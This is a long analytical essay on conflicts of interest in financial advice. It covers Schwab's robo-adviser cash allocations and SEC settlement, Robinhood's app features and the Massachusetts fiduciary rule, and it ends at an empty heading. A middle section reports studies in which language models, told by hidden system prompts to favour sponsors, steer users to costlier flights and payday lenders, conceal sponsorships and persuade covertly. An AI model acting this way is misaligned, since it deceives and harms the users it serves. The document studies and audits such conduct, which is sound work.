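In 2015 Charles Schwab, a US broker that also owns a bank, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser with no advisory fee or commissions. Clients paid only the running costs of the exchange-traded funds they held. Most rivals charge an advisory fee, with a median of 0.25 percent a year according to the investment research firm Morningstar (2025). Anyone grading the service's incentive compatibility from its price list would probably have rated it highly.

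### How the free service earned money

Every portfolio had to include some cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients, as described in the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab therefore earned more when portfolios held more cash. If a client had $10,000 in cash, and the bank earned 3 percent on it and paid her 1 percent, the bank made $200 a year before its own costs.

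From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. It also said the service would seek optimal returns and advertised it as having no hidden fees. But according to the SEC's account in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, Schwab's own analysis had found that the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk under most market conditions. The SEC's enforcement director said Schwab set the amount of cash based on how much money the company wanted to make.

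Three Schwab subsidiaries settled with the SEC in June 2022 for $186.5 million. About $52 million of this was profit from the conduct plus interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. They accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and marketing.

If Schwab gained roughly $52 million, a firm that cared only about money would expect to lose from such a scheme only if its chance of being caught was above 52/187, or about 28 percent. This calculation leaves out the damage to its reputation, which could matter more to a company of Schwab's size.

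The SEC charged Schwab over what it told clients, and the settlement didn't require Schwab to give up the cash allocations. Investors had also brought a class action alleging that the allocations themselves breached Schwab's fiduciary duty, but a federal judge in California dismissed it six days before the settlement, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC slams Schwab for $186M over misleading no hidden fee ads* (2022) reports. So the SEC case is good evidence that Schwab misled its clients, but it didn't establish how much cash a loyal adviser could have recommended.

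### What 10 percent in cash costs

Suppose a client invests $100,000 and the robo-adviser keeps 10 percent of it in cash, which earns 5 percentage points a year less than the rest. She gives up $500 in the first year, or 0.5 percent of her portfolio. If the portfolio would otherwise have grown by 6 percent a year, it now grows by 5.5 percent. After 20 years she has about $291,800 instead of $320,700, a difference of roughly $29,000. A fee of 0.5 percent a year, twice the median fee, would have cost her about the same.

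This overstates the harm if the cash also makes her portfolio safer. Portfolio theory has a standard way to put the two on one scale:

value to the client = expected return − ½ × risk aversion × variance

With the stock figures used earlier (5 points a year above cash, with a standard deviation of 16 percent), a client whose risk aversion is about 1.95 should hold only stocks. Moving a tenth of her $100,000 into cash lowers her expected return by $500 a year, but the reduction in risk is worth about $475 to her, so she is only about $25 worse off. Because small departures from the best portfolio usually cost little, a critic can't treat the whole forgone return as a hidden fee.

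If the bank pays her one percentage point less than she could get on equally safe cash elsewhere, she loses another $100 a year without reducing her risk, which brings her total loss to $125.

Schwab's own analysis made holding cash look worse than this example does. It compared portfolios with the same risk, so clients weren't getting lower risk in exchange for the lower return. One likely reason is that bonds can also steady a portfolio and usually pay more than a bank deposit.

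### When a provider steers its clients

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have studied advisers who earn commissions but also lose something when a product doesn't suit the customer. The loss might come from a guilty conscience, a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. In simple terms, an adviser or provider like this steers the client towards the worse option when

extra profit > weight on the client's loss × client's loss

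The weight is how many dollars of its own profit the provider would give up to save the client one dollar. A provider that cares only about profit and can't be caught has a weight of zero, so it steers the client whenever doing so would increase its profit.

In the example, the bank makes $200 a year from the client's cash. If holding the cash leaves her $500 a year worse off, the provider steers her into it only if the weight it gives her money relative to its own is below 0.4. If she loses $125 a year, it does so at any weight below 1.6, so even a provider that valued her money as highly as its own, with a weight of 1, would put her in cash.

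The duty of loyalty is stricter than that. An adviser may not take $125 from a client on the grounds that it gains $200. So an advice system trained to maximise the combined welfare of client and provider would breach the duty, even though that objective sounds fair.

The condition also helps explain why a provider might prefer holding clients' money in cash to charging a fee. A client can see a $250 fee on her statement and complain about it or move to a competitor. She is much less likely to notice $250 in returns she never received. A loss that is harder to see threatens the provider's reputation less, which lowers the effective weight.

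*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) distinguishes customers who are wary of an adviser's incentives from those who naively assume that the advice is unbiased. Commissions can be useful when customers are wary, because they give the adviser a reason to learn which product fits, but they become a way to exploit customers who are naive. A client who believes that her robo-adviser has no hidden fees is naive in this sense, and Schwab's advertising encouraged that belief.

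### The case for holding cash

Schwab has never accepted that the cash was bad for clients. After the settlement, its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* defended the allocation and said the service had delivered strong performance for each portfolio's level of risk. The company argues on its product page, *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios*, that cash makes a portfolio more stable, gives clients quick access to money and helps them sit through a downturn without selling. Federal deposit insurance also covers the cash up to $250,000 per depositor.

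These arguments are reasonable. The simple portfolio formula, which includes only stocks and cash, would put about half of a fairly cautious client's money in cash. A retired client who lives off her savings also has an obvious use for cash.

But the same arguments are weaker for some of Schwab's own sample clients. The product page describes a 65-year-old retiree with 15 percent in cash, a 40-year-old father saving for college with 10.5 percent, and a 30-year-old with 6.9 percent. The 30-year-old is saving for retirement, wants growth and calls herself an aggressive investor. She has little need for quick access to this money, and even less if she has an emergency fund at another bank. Schwab says its questionnaire covers goals, risk tolerance and timeline, so it may not cover savings held elsewhere.

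A better defence is that clients have to pay for the service somehow. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, on a site that may earn commissions from sign-ups, quotes Schwab's June 2026 brochure as saying that the program is "not free of charge" and that clients of similar programs might expect to pay 0.30 percent a year, or $300 on $100,000. A client with 10 percent in cash does better under Schwab's arrangement than by paying that fee if the gap between the return on her other investments and the return on her cash is under 3 percentage points, even ignoring the lower risk of holding cash. With 30 percent in cash, the most that Schwab's portfolios hold, the gap would have to be under 1 point.

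Charging clients through cash also costs some of them more than others. If the bank makes one percentage point on cash, it earns $69 a year from the 30-year-old for every $100,000 she invests, and $150 from the retiree. Schwab therefore earns more on its deposits when its questionnaire classifies people as cautious. A provider that earns its money from stock funds has the opposite incentive, so an auditor can't assume that conflicts of interest always push clients towards more risk.

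We can test whether a cash allocation is an investment decision by changing how the provider gets paid and seeing whether the allocation changes. Schwab's competitor Ally Invest, the investing arm of an online bank, offered something close to this test when Morningstar reviewed its robo-adviser, which came in two versions. One charged 0.30 percent a year and held 2 percent in cash, while the other had no advisory fee and held 30 percent in cash. Both came in the same five risk levels, from conservative to aggressive growth, so it's hard to see an investment reason for the difference.

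Ally put clients in the cash-heavy version by default. If cash earns 5 percentage points less than the rest of the portfolio, the extra 28 percent in cash costs a client with $100,000 about $1,400 a year in expected returns and saves her a $300 fee. Her portfolio is safer, but she could have achieved that by choosing a more cautious risk level. Morningstar called the amount of cash "egregious". Ally did show clients both prices, so the trade-off was much easier to find than at Schwab before 2018.

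### A well-documented product

The settlement is compatible with Feng and colleagues' praise for the product's documentation. A complete log for the 40-year-old father would contain his answers, the risk profile they produced, the model portfolio for that profile and each trade that followed. A reviewer could rerun the software and get 10.5 percent in cash every time. The log would be accurate, but the reviewer could not learn from it why the model portfolio had 10.5 percent in cash rather than 2 percent, because people at the company chose that figure before he signed up.

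The documents that mattered in the Schwab case were internal analyses of how the cash would affect returns. To assess loyalty, a reviewer needs records like these that show which allocations the firm considered and rejected, what it expected clients to earn under each, and what it expected to earn itself. Feng and colleagues' reasons-for-advice log would include these only if the provider treated portfolio design as part of the advice. The SEC can demand a firm's internal records, but an outside researcher testing the software with invented clients can't.

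Such a researcher could still have submitted a thousand client profiles and found that every portfolio held cash, whatever the client's answers, and that all the cash went to Schwab's own bank. Each fact is a good reason to ask for the internal analysis, though neither proves disloyalty.

### Cash and in-house funds in 2026

Schwab closed the premium version of its robo-adviser, which included human planners, early in 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed*. The basic service continues with no advisory fee, and clients must still hold part of their portfolio in cash. Under Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024), that cash can be held only in an account at Schwab's bank.

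The interest rate on the cash is now close to what clients could get elsewhere. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program* states that the bank matches the yield on one share class of a Schwab government money fund, which was 3.21 percent from June 1, 2026. The following month, WTOP News' *5 Best Schwab Money Market Funds* (2026) listed Schwab's main taxable money funds at 3.4 to 3.5 percent. A client with $10,000 in cash therefore loses about $20 to $30 a year in interest. Most of the cost of holding cash in 2026 is the return she gives up by not holding stocks and bonds. The gap in interest rates may not stay this narrow, because the bank can change how it sets its rate with 30 days' notice to Schwab.

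Schwab's disclosure has improved, but unevenly. The page about the interest rate states plainly that Schwab's bank earns income on the cash. The main product page lists cash among the sources of revenue that let Schwab avoid charging a fee, but the entry on cash explains why it is good for a portfolio without explaining how Schwab makes money from it. The entry also notes that some alternatives outside the program pay more.

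Independent reviewers have mixed views of the service. Morningstar rated it above average in 2025, but *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (Morningstar, 2025) observed that a cash share of 6 to 30 percent "curbs volatility but hampers returns". The *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review* cites a real account with 60 percent in stocks that an outside firm tracks against a benchmark. The account beat the benchmark over the year to March 2026 but trailed it over three, five and eight years. The longer-term results are consistent with cash lowering returns, but the account also held unusually many foreign stocks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cash.

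In-house funds create a similar conflict of interest. The Schwab affiliate that monitors and reviews the fund selection also collects management fees on the Schwab funds in the portfolios. Schwab also receives payments from outside funds on the list, which may weaken its preference for its own funds. Morningstar's *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?* accepts in-house funds if they are sound and reasonably priced, but the framework's "cost-dominance or justify" rule would require more.

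Fidelity Go, a robo-adviser from another large US broker, builds portfolios entirely from Fidelity's own funds, but these funds have no annual charge, according to NerdWallet's *Best Robo-Advisors* (2026). Fidelity instead charges an advisory fee of 0.35 percent a year on accounts of $25,000 or more. It therefore earns no extra fund fees by choosing one of these funds over another, and clients can compare its price directly with the 0.25 percent that Betterment and Wealthfront charge. Counting in-house funds would make Fidelity Go look worse than Schwab, even though its incentives in choosing funds are probably better.

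Cash outside robo-advisers is a much bigger business. Schwab paid 0.01 percent on idle cash in ordinary brokerage accounts in May 2026, when large money funds averaged 3.44 percent, according to Mint's *AI could kill the brokerage industry's cash cow*. At those rates, a customer with $10,000 would earn $1 a year instead of $344. Such cash contributes to net interest income, which made up almost half of Schwab's revenue in the first quarter. Shares in Schwab and two competitors fell when JPMorgan Chase disclosed in April that it was developing an AI tool to move customers' money automatically to accounts that pay more.

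Schwab has responded in part by competing for the cash. Shaw (2026) reports in *RIAs working with Schwab get higher-yielding option for clients' cash* that in September Schwab began offering such an option to clients of the independent advisers who use its platform. But a broker that builds its own language-model adviser has a strong reason not to have it bring up higher-yielding options for cash. The adviser could answer every question about stocks and bonds correctly, recommend nothing that pays the broker a commission, and still leave the customer's $10,000 where it is. An audit that examined only its recommendations would miss this, so the test clients should include some with idle cash who don't ask about it.

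## Language models given a hidden interest in what they recommend

Schwab built its financial interest in clients holding cash into its model portfolios before any client signed up. The provider of a language-model adviser can similarly build in its own interest by adding one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the client never sees. Researchers can write such a sentence and measure how it affects the advice.

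### Advising on the company that built you

In *FINTRUST*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) published a set of test questions for financial language models, including some on conflicts of interest. For these, they randomly paired a company whose share price was about to rise (Company A) with one whose price was about to fall (Company B). They gave eleven models recent prices and social media posts for both companies and asked which had better prospects.

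The researchers used the system prompt to tell the model that it was an investment adviser developed by either Company A or Company B, and they treat the developer as its owner. In half of the prompts, they also told it to be aware of transparency when making suggestions. A loyal adviser should choose Company A in all four versions.

Hu and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour the falling company when it is the owner, but their detailed results show a much smaller effect than this conclusion suggests. The table shows how often seven of the models chose the rising company and how often they mentioned the ownership.

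| Model | Rising company is owner | Falling company is owner | Falling company is owner, transparency demanded | Mentioned ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 4.7% |
| Fin-R1 | 98.9% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | 91.2% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 5.0% |
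| DianJin-R1 | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 14.1% |

All eleven models chose the rising company at least 75 percent of the time, even when the falling company was the owner. Without the transparency demand, changing the owner lowered that share by just under 3 percentage points on average, and by 6.5 points for the most affected model, XuanYuan-FinX1.

Demanding transparency had mixed effects, although Hu and colleagues report that it backfired. When the falling company owned the model, the demand made six models choose worse and the other five slightly better, and the average change was about half a point. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 chose the falling company only when that company owned it and the prompt demanded transparency. Its explanation cited the price pattern, favourable healthcare posts and options trading, but not its owner.

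The models rarely mentioned ownership, with rates from 0.46 percent for Fin-R1 to 14.10 percent for DianJin-R1. The highest rate may overstate what clients would be told, because for DianJin-R1 and three other models the researchers counted mentions in the reasoning, the working text a model produces before its answer, which a client may never see. Among models graded on the explanation they gave, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 7.19 percent. However, the prompt allowed only a choice and a concise reason in a fixed format, which left little room to disclose anything.

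The test also differs greatly from advising a client. It has no client whose goals the model could put ahead of its owner's, and a wrong price forecast isn't disloyal in itself.

Several models were also right more than 90 percent of the time, which is suspicious because short-term share prices are very hard to predict. The published prompt may explain some of this accuracy, because it included a sample answer with "A" already filled in, and Company A was always the one that rose. A model that copied the sample would appear both accurate and loyal. If some models did this, ownership had less chance to change their answers, and the test understates their bias. All of the general-purpose models tested are also out of date.

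### Sponsored flights and payday loans

Effects are larger when the system prompt asks the model to favour particular companies. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random each time, so a model's bias towards a particular airline can't explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

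In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and, if so, how it described it. The table combines both experiments, averaged over user types and reasoning levels. The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the alternative.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
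|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Of these four models, Grok steered users the most and disclosed the sponsorship most often, while Claude steered the least and almost never disclosed it. Neither one would satisfy the duty of loyalty. An auditor who graded only disclosure would rank the four in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

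The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a fact-checker would have passed every reply.

They also varied the commission (1, 10 or 20 percent) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), and fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's starting preference for the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the user's loss and γ is its sensitivity to the company's gain. An extra $700 is 35 percent of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but only 0.35 percent for someone with $200,000. Most models had a high α and a positive β, while γ was usually smaller and sometimes negative. They favoured sponsors because they were prompted to, and the amount the sponsor paid made less difference. However, some models already chose the sponsored flight nearly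 every time, so a higher commission may not have been able to raise that rate much.

The test closest to financial advice involved payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. A user in serious financial trouble asked for help, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote certain payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1 percent of replies. All the other models did so in more than 60 percent, including GPT-5.1 at 71 percent.

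*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. A keyword search counted 1,158 of 1,200 replies as promoting payday lending, but it would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if none of them was miscounted, the true overcount could be close to 10 percent.

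*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight experiment shows only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. Both points are fair, and the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT or Grok steers its own users. But the duty of loyalty forbids an adviser from following its provider's instructions when doing so harms the client. Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders also shows that a model can weigh a sponsor's request rather than automatically follow it.

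### Asking for loyalty

If models follow instructions, a provider could instruct them to put the client first. Wu and colleagues tried this, and it reduced steering in many models, though often not to zero. It had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when the prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. Bakshi and colleagues' fiduciary instruction did no harm, but it barely changed how steady the portfolio advice was. A provider that adds such an instruction needs to test its effect on the model it uses.

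A client can protect herself better by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues had the user do this, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or word fragments), sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent on average for the ten downloadable models, and from 53 percent to zero for the two from OpenAI.

A table works well for flights because they differ mainly in price and everybody knows to look at it. A client who asked for a table of robo-advisers might get columns for advisory fees and minimum balances, but none for what the cash allocation costs her.

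### Telling people about the sponsor

A persuasive chatbot can undo much of the benefit of disclosing a conflict of interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

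| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels together lowered the rate by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance. The effect came from persuasion, since putting the sponsored books first made little difference by itself. When the chatbot tried to persuade people openly but without labels, fewer than one in four reported noticing any bias.

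Most of these readers probably lost little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were as good on average as the rest. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 percent of participants in the persuasion groups took a dollar instead of their book. Sponsorship of financial products isn't random. A fund that pays for recommendations has to recover the money, usually through its fees, so the sponsored fund will tend to be the worse deal.

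Salvi and colleagues' result also suggests that a client may read the label, understand it and follow the recommendation anyway. This is a harder case than a client who doesn't understand the conflict.

Disclosure is also easy to measure wrongly. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the replies could read the advisers' hidden reasoning. It often counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so the advisers appeared to conceal sponsorship only 3 percent of the time. With the reasoning removed, the average concealment rate for the downloadable models was 72 percent. The 14.10 percent figure in Hu and colleagues' test has the same weakness.

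### Advertising in general chatbots

OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. Google extended advertising in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December.

An advertisement shown beside an answer doesn't necessarily change it. The experiments above used prompts that researchers wrote, and none measured whether ChatGPT's advertisers influence its recommendations.

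Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an assistant has a hidden interest in what it recommends. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations. They add that developers of such assistants have no standard way to disclose conflicts of interest and are not specifically required to.

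### Changing only the provider's interest

The experiments suggest a direct test of loyalty. An auditor gives the adviser the same client twice and changes only what the provider gains. If the recommendation changes more than random variation would explain, the provider's interest caused the change.

Suppose an adviser can recommend either of two funds that track the same index, one charging 0.1 percent a year and the other 0.9 percent. The auditor submits 1,000 client profiles, each with $100,000 to invest. In one version the provider earns nothing from either fund, and in the other it earns a commission on the expensive one. Between the two versions, 60 clients switch to the expensive fund and 20 switch away from it. Then

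steering = (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points

If the commission had no effect, the 80 switches would split about evenly, and the difference between the two groups would have a standard deviation of √80, or about 9. A difference of 40 is more than four times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If 6 of 100 clients switched one way and 2 the other, the steering would also be 4 points, but chance could easily explain it. An auditor looking for effects as small as those in Hu and colleagues' test therefore needs many clients.

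The auditor can also calculate what the steering costs clients. Each client in the expensive fund pays $800 more a year, so the net 40 clients lose a total of $32,000 a year. This figure is more useful than the 4 points because a small bias towards a terrible product can do more harm than a large bias towards a slightly worse one.

Models also have their own investment preferences. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) warns that a model may favour technology companies even when the firm that uses it wants to focus on energy. An auditor can separate the effect of such a preference from the effect of the provider's interest by reversing that interest. For example, an adviser might recommend a technology fund to 70 percent of clients when the provider has no stake, 74 percent when the provider earns money from that fund, and 66 percent when it earns money from an energy fund instead. The provider's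 interest would then move the advice by 4 percentage points in either direction.

The test clients should differ in wealth. The models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poor. Some models showed the opposite pattern in other experiments, so an average across clients could hide a group that the adviser treats badly. Because the models reacted only weakly to the size of the commission, the auditor should compare the adviser's recommendations with and without a commission, as well as with a small and a large one.

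All this requires access to the system prompt, which the provider and perhaps a regulator would have. An outsider could compare an adviser's recommendations before and after its provider signs a deal with a fund company. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the provider may have changed the model or the fund list at the same time.

### What the comparison misses

Suppose the provider's menu contains only its own funds, and its cheapest stock fund costs 0.6 percent a year. An outside fund that tracks the same index costs 0.1 percent. The adviser recommends the 0.6 percent fund regardless of the commissions described in the prompt, because it is the best fund on the menu. The adviser therefore gets a perfect steering score of zero, even though a client with $100,000 invested pays $500 a year more than they would in the outside fund.

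To catch this, the auditor has to change the list of products the adviser can recommend. If the adviser switches to the outside fund once it is added, the problem is the provider's choice of products, not the model. An audit of Schwab's robo-adviser would have needed a similar change, because its cash allocations were preset and would have stayed the same in a paired test.

An interest can also come from the model's training, in which case changing the prompt won't remove it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents built software that needed an AI service. Given a free choice, Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's tools more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex essentially always chose OpenAI's. When researchers told the agents that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude mostly didn't.

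This could happen without either company intending it, because a model may have learned more about its maker's tools than about others. But for the same reason, an investment firm that trained a model on its own research and product literature could end up with an adviser that favors the firm's funds. An auditor could check for this by giving models from several companies the same clients and menu of options.

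A provider might also try ten system prompts and keep the one that brings in the most money, without ever telling the model about the provider's financial interest. A paired test that added or removed a sentence about commissions might then show no difference, because the chosen prompt steers clients in another way, perhaps by playing down fees. As with Schwab's portfolios, the auditor would need the provider's records of the prompts it rejected.

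## Robinhood and the SEC's withdrawn rule on conflicts in software

Robinhood, a US broker founded in 2013, lets customers trade shares, exchange-traded funds and options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price) in a phone app without paying commission. It calls itself "self-directed", which means customers choose their own investments. But Robinhood earned more when customers traded more, and it decided what they saw when they opened the app.

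### How customers' trading became revenue

When a customer orders a share, her broker usually sends the order to a trading firm. That firm sells shares for slightly more than it pays for them, and it may give the broker part of the difference, a practice called payment for order flow. In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth*, Justice Wendlandt (2023) points out that such payments tie a broker's revenue to the number of trades. They may also tempt the broker to use the trading firm that pays it most instead of the one that gives customers the best price.

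Suppose the broker receives 20 cents an order. A customer who trades once a month brings in $2.40 a year. One who trades five times on each of 250 trading days brings in $250, more than a typical Robinhood customer had in her account. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), the median account held about $240 and the median customer was about 31 years old for part of the period it covers. About half the customers had never invested before.

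Commission-free trading benefited customers with small accounts. A $5 commission would take about 2 percent of a $240 account on every trade. Robinhood says its example pushed other brokers to drop commissions.

The same app encouraged beginners to trade. One of the first things a new customer might see was a list of stocks that Robinhood had picked for their popularity on its platform. After depositing money, some customers got a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and led to a list of the stocks whose prices were changing most. Another notification suggested the 100 most popular stocks to anyone who couldn't decide. The app showed digital confetti after a customer's first trade. New customers scratched a picture of a lottery ticket to reveal a free share. People on the waiting list for a cash management product could move up by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000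 times a day, which brought them back to the app even though the taps earned Robinhood no payment for order flow.

Over 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. Twenty-five of them made 125,790 trades in total, or about 5,000 each. These are extreme cases, roughly one in 2,400 of Robinhood's approximately 487,000 Massachusetts accounts. They show that the app let beginners trade excessively, but not that the notifications caused this.

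### Buying what catches the eye

Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*. They studied whether Robinhood customers were especially likely to trade stocks that had caught their attention.

Researchers used Robinhood's outages to compare its customers with other small investors. During an outage, Robinhood's customers can't trade but everyone else can. The outages reduced trading most in the stocks that were attracting the most attention. If Robinhood's customers traded the same mix of stocks as other small investors, the outages would have reduced trading in all stocks by about the same proportion.

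Barber and colleagues attribute this partly to Robinhood attracting beginners, who might chase exciting stocks on any platform, but conclude that the app's own features also contributed.

The stocks that Robinhood customers bought most heavily each day had an average abnormal return of −4.7 percent over the next 20 days, according to the paper's abstract, which The Evidence-Based Investor reprints. An abnormal return is a stock's actual return minus the return expected given the rest of the market. UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?* reports a 9 percent fall after the most extreme episodes of herding, based on an earlier version of the paper. The usual explanation is that a rush of buyers pushes the price too high and it then drops back. Professional traders noticed the pattern and bet against the same stocks.

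The 4.7 percent covers only the day's most heavily bought stocks, not customers' whole portfolios, but it gives a sense of how lopsided this conflict of interest can be. A customer who puts $1,000 into one of those stocks at the end of the day can expect to end up about $47 behind, while her broker earns 20 cents on the order. Under the steering condition used for Schwab's cash, a broker would knowingly encourage that purchase only if it gave her money less than half a percent of the weight it gave its own. It's more likely that nobody compared the two amounts, and a team that measures clicks and trades can unintentionally keep a harmful feature for years.

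Robinhood could have measured the effect of each notification by withholding it from a random half of new customers. If 30 percent of customers who received it traded within a week, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't receive it, the notification raised the share who traded by 6 percentage points. Technology companies routinely run tests like this to choose features, so a regulator who wants to know how a feature affects customers should ask for the results.

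### A fiduciary rule for brokers

William Galvin, the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, regulates securities in the state. He had urged the SEC to hold brokers to the same fiduciary standard as investment advisers. When the SEC adopted a weaker best-interest rule in 2019, he wrote his own fiduciary rule, which the state issued in March 2020.

The Massachusetts rule holds brokers to duties of "utmost care and loyalty" to their customers when they give advice or recommend an investment, a strategy or an account. Brokers must disclose every material conflict of interest, make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid it, eliminate it if they can't avoid it, and reduce it if they can do neither. Their advice must disregard everyone's interests except the customer's. Under the rule, disclosing conflicts "alone does not meet or demonstrate the duty of loyalty". In that respect,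 the rule is stricter than the SEC's 2019 interpretation for advisers, which lets a client consent to many conflicts after full disclosure.

Galvin brought a case against Robinhood in 2020, arguing that its lists, notifications and other features were in effect recommendations, made without considering whether they served each customer's interest. Robinhood denied this and sued in April 2021 to have the rule struck down. It won in March 2022, when a lower-court judge held that Galvin had exceeded his authority, as NAPA recounts. The state's highest court unanimously reversed that decision in August 2023.

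Robinhood argued that the law traditionally treats brokers differently from advisers. Wendlandt, writing for the court, answered that brokers had themselves blurred the distinction by offering advice, calling their staff "advisers" and changing how they earned money, and that investors could no longer tell the two apart. Robinhood also argued that the SEC's rule set an upper limit on what states could demand. The court found no sign that Congress or the SEC had intended such a limit, since both knew that several states already imposed fiduciary duties on brokers and neither chose to override them.

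A third argument relied on a 2001 Massachusetts decision, under which a broker who only carries out a customer's orders generally owes her no broad fiduciary duty. The court did not overturn that decision, but held that the new rule adds a separate protection, which the state can enforce in addition to any claims the customer could bring in her own lawsuit.

### "Self-directed"

The court upheld the rule without deciding whether it applied to Robinhood. The duty begins only when a broker gives advice or makes a recommendation, and Robinhood said it did neither.

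Robinhood's position is easiest to defend for the lists that customers had to look for. Newspapers print tables of the most-traded shares, and nobody thinks a newspaper owes its readers a fiduciary duty. The notifications are harder to defend, because Robinhood chose who received them, sent them just after a customer had deposited money, and worded them as help for somebody who didn't know what to buy. I would call them recommendations, though weak ones, since they pointed to a list rather than a single stock.

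If the notifications were recommendations, Robinhood could hardly have complied with the fiduciary rule, because a message sent to everybody can't take account of each customer's goals and finances. If they weren't, the fiduciary rule didn't apply to them, and neither did the suitability standard or the SEC's best-interest rule, which also depend on a recommendation. A broker could then design an app to make beginners trade as often as possible and owe them no duty of loyalty over it, provided it never told anyone what to buy.

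Intent elicitation, one of Feng and colleagues' three measures, is of little use here because Robinhood's customers weren't asking it for a plan. Incentive compatibility, another of the three, is more useful because it covers how the provider makes money, whether or not the provider gives advice.

The parties settled in January 2024, so no court decided the point. Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings about its app. The settlement lists failures to observe "high standards of commercial honor" and to supervise properly, but no violation of the fiduciary rule. The payment covers a 2021 data breach as well as the app's design.

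For Massachusetts customers, Robinhood gave up features that imitate games of chance, general notifications that promote particular lists, and confetti and other celebrations tied to how often people trade. It had already dropped most of these by January 2022. It may keep its lists of popular stocks if it labels them as based on its own data. Payment for order flow continues, so Robinhood still has a reason to encourage trades and has lost only some of its methods for doing so. A Robinhood spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the company rejects the idea that any part of its app was ever "gamified" (*Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, 2024).

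The settlement also describes Robinhood's failure to learn about its customers. Robinhood used software to decide who could trade options, and the software approved people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading them. It also approved people it had rejected minutes earlier. A customer could keep changing her answers until the software approved her, and Robinhood had little financial reason to stop her because it earned money on each trade.

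### What the SEC proposed in 2023

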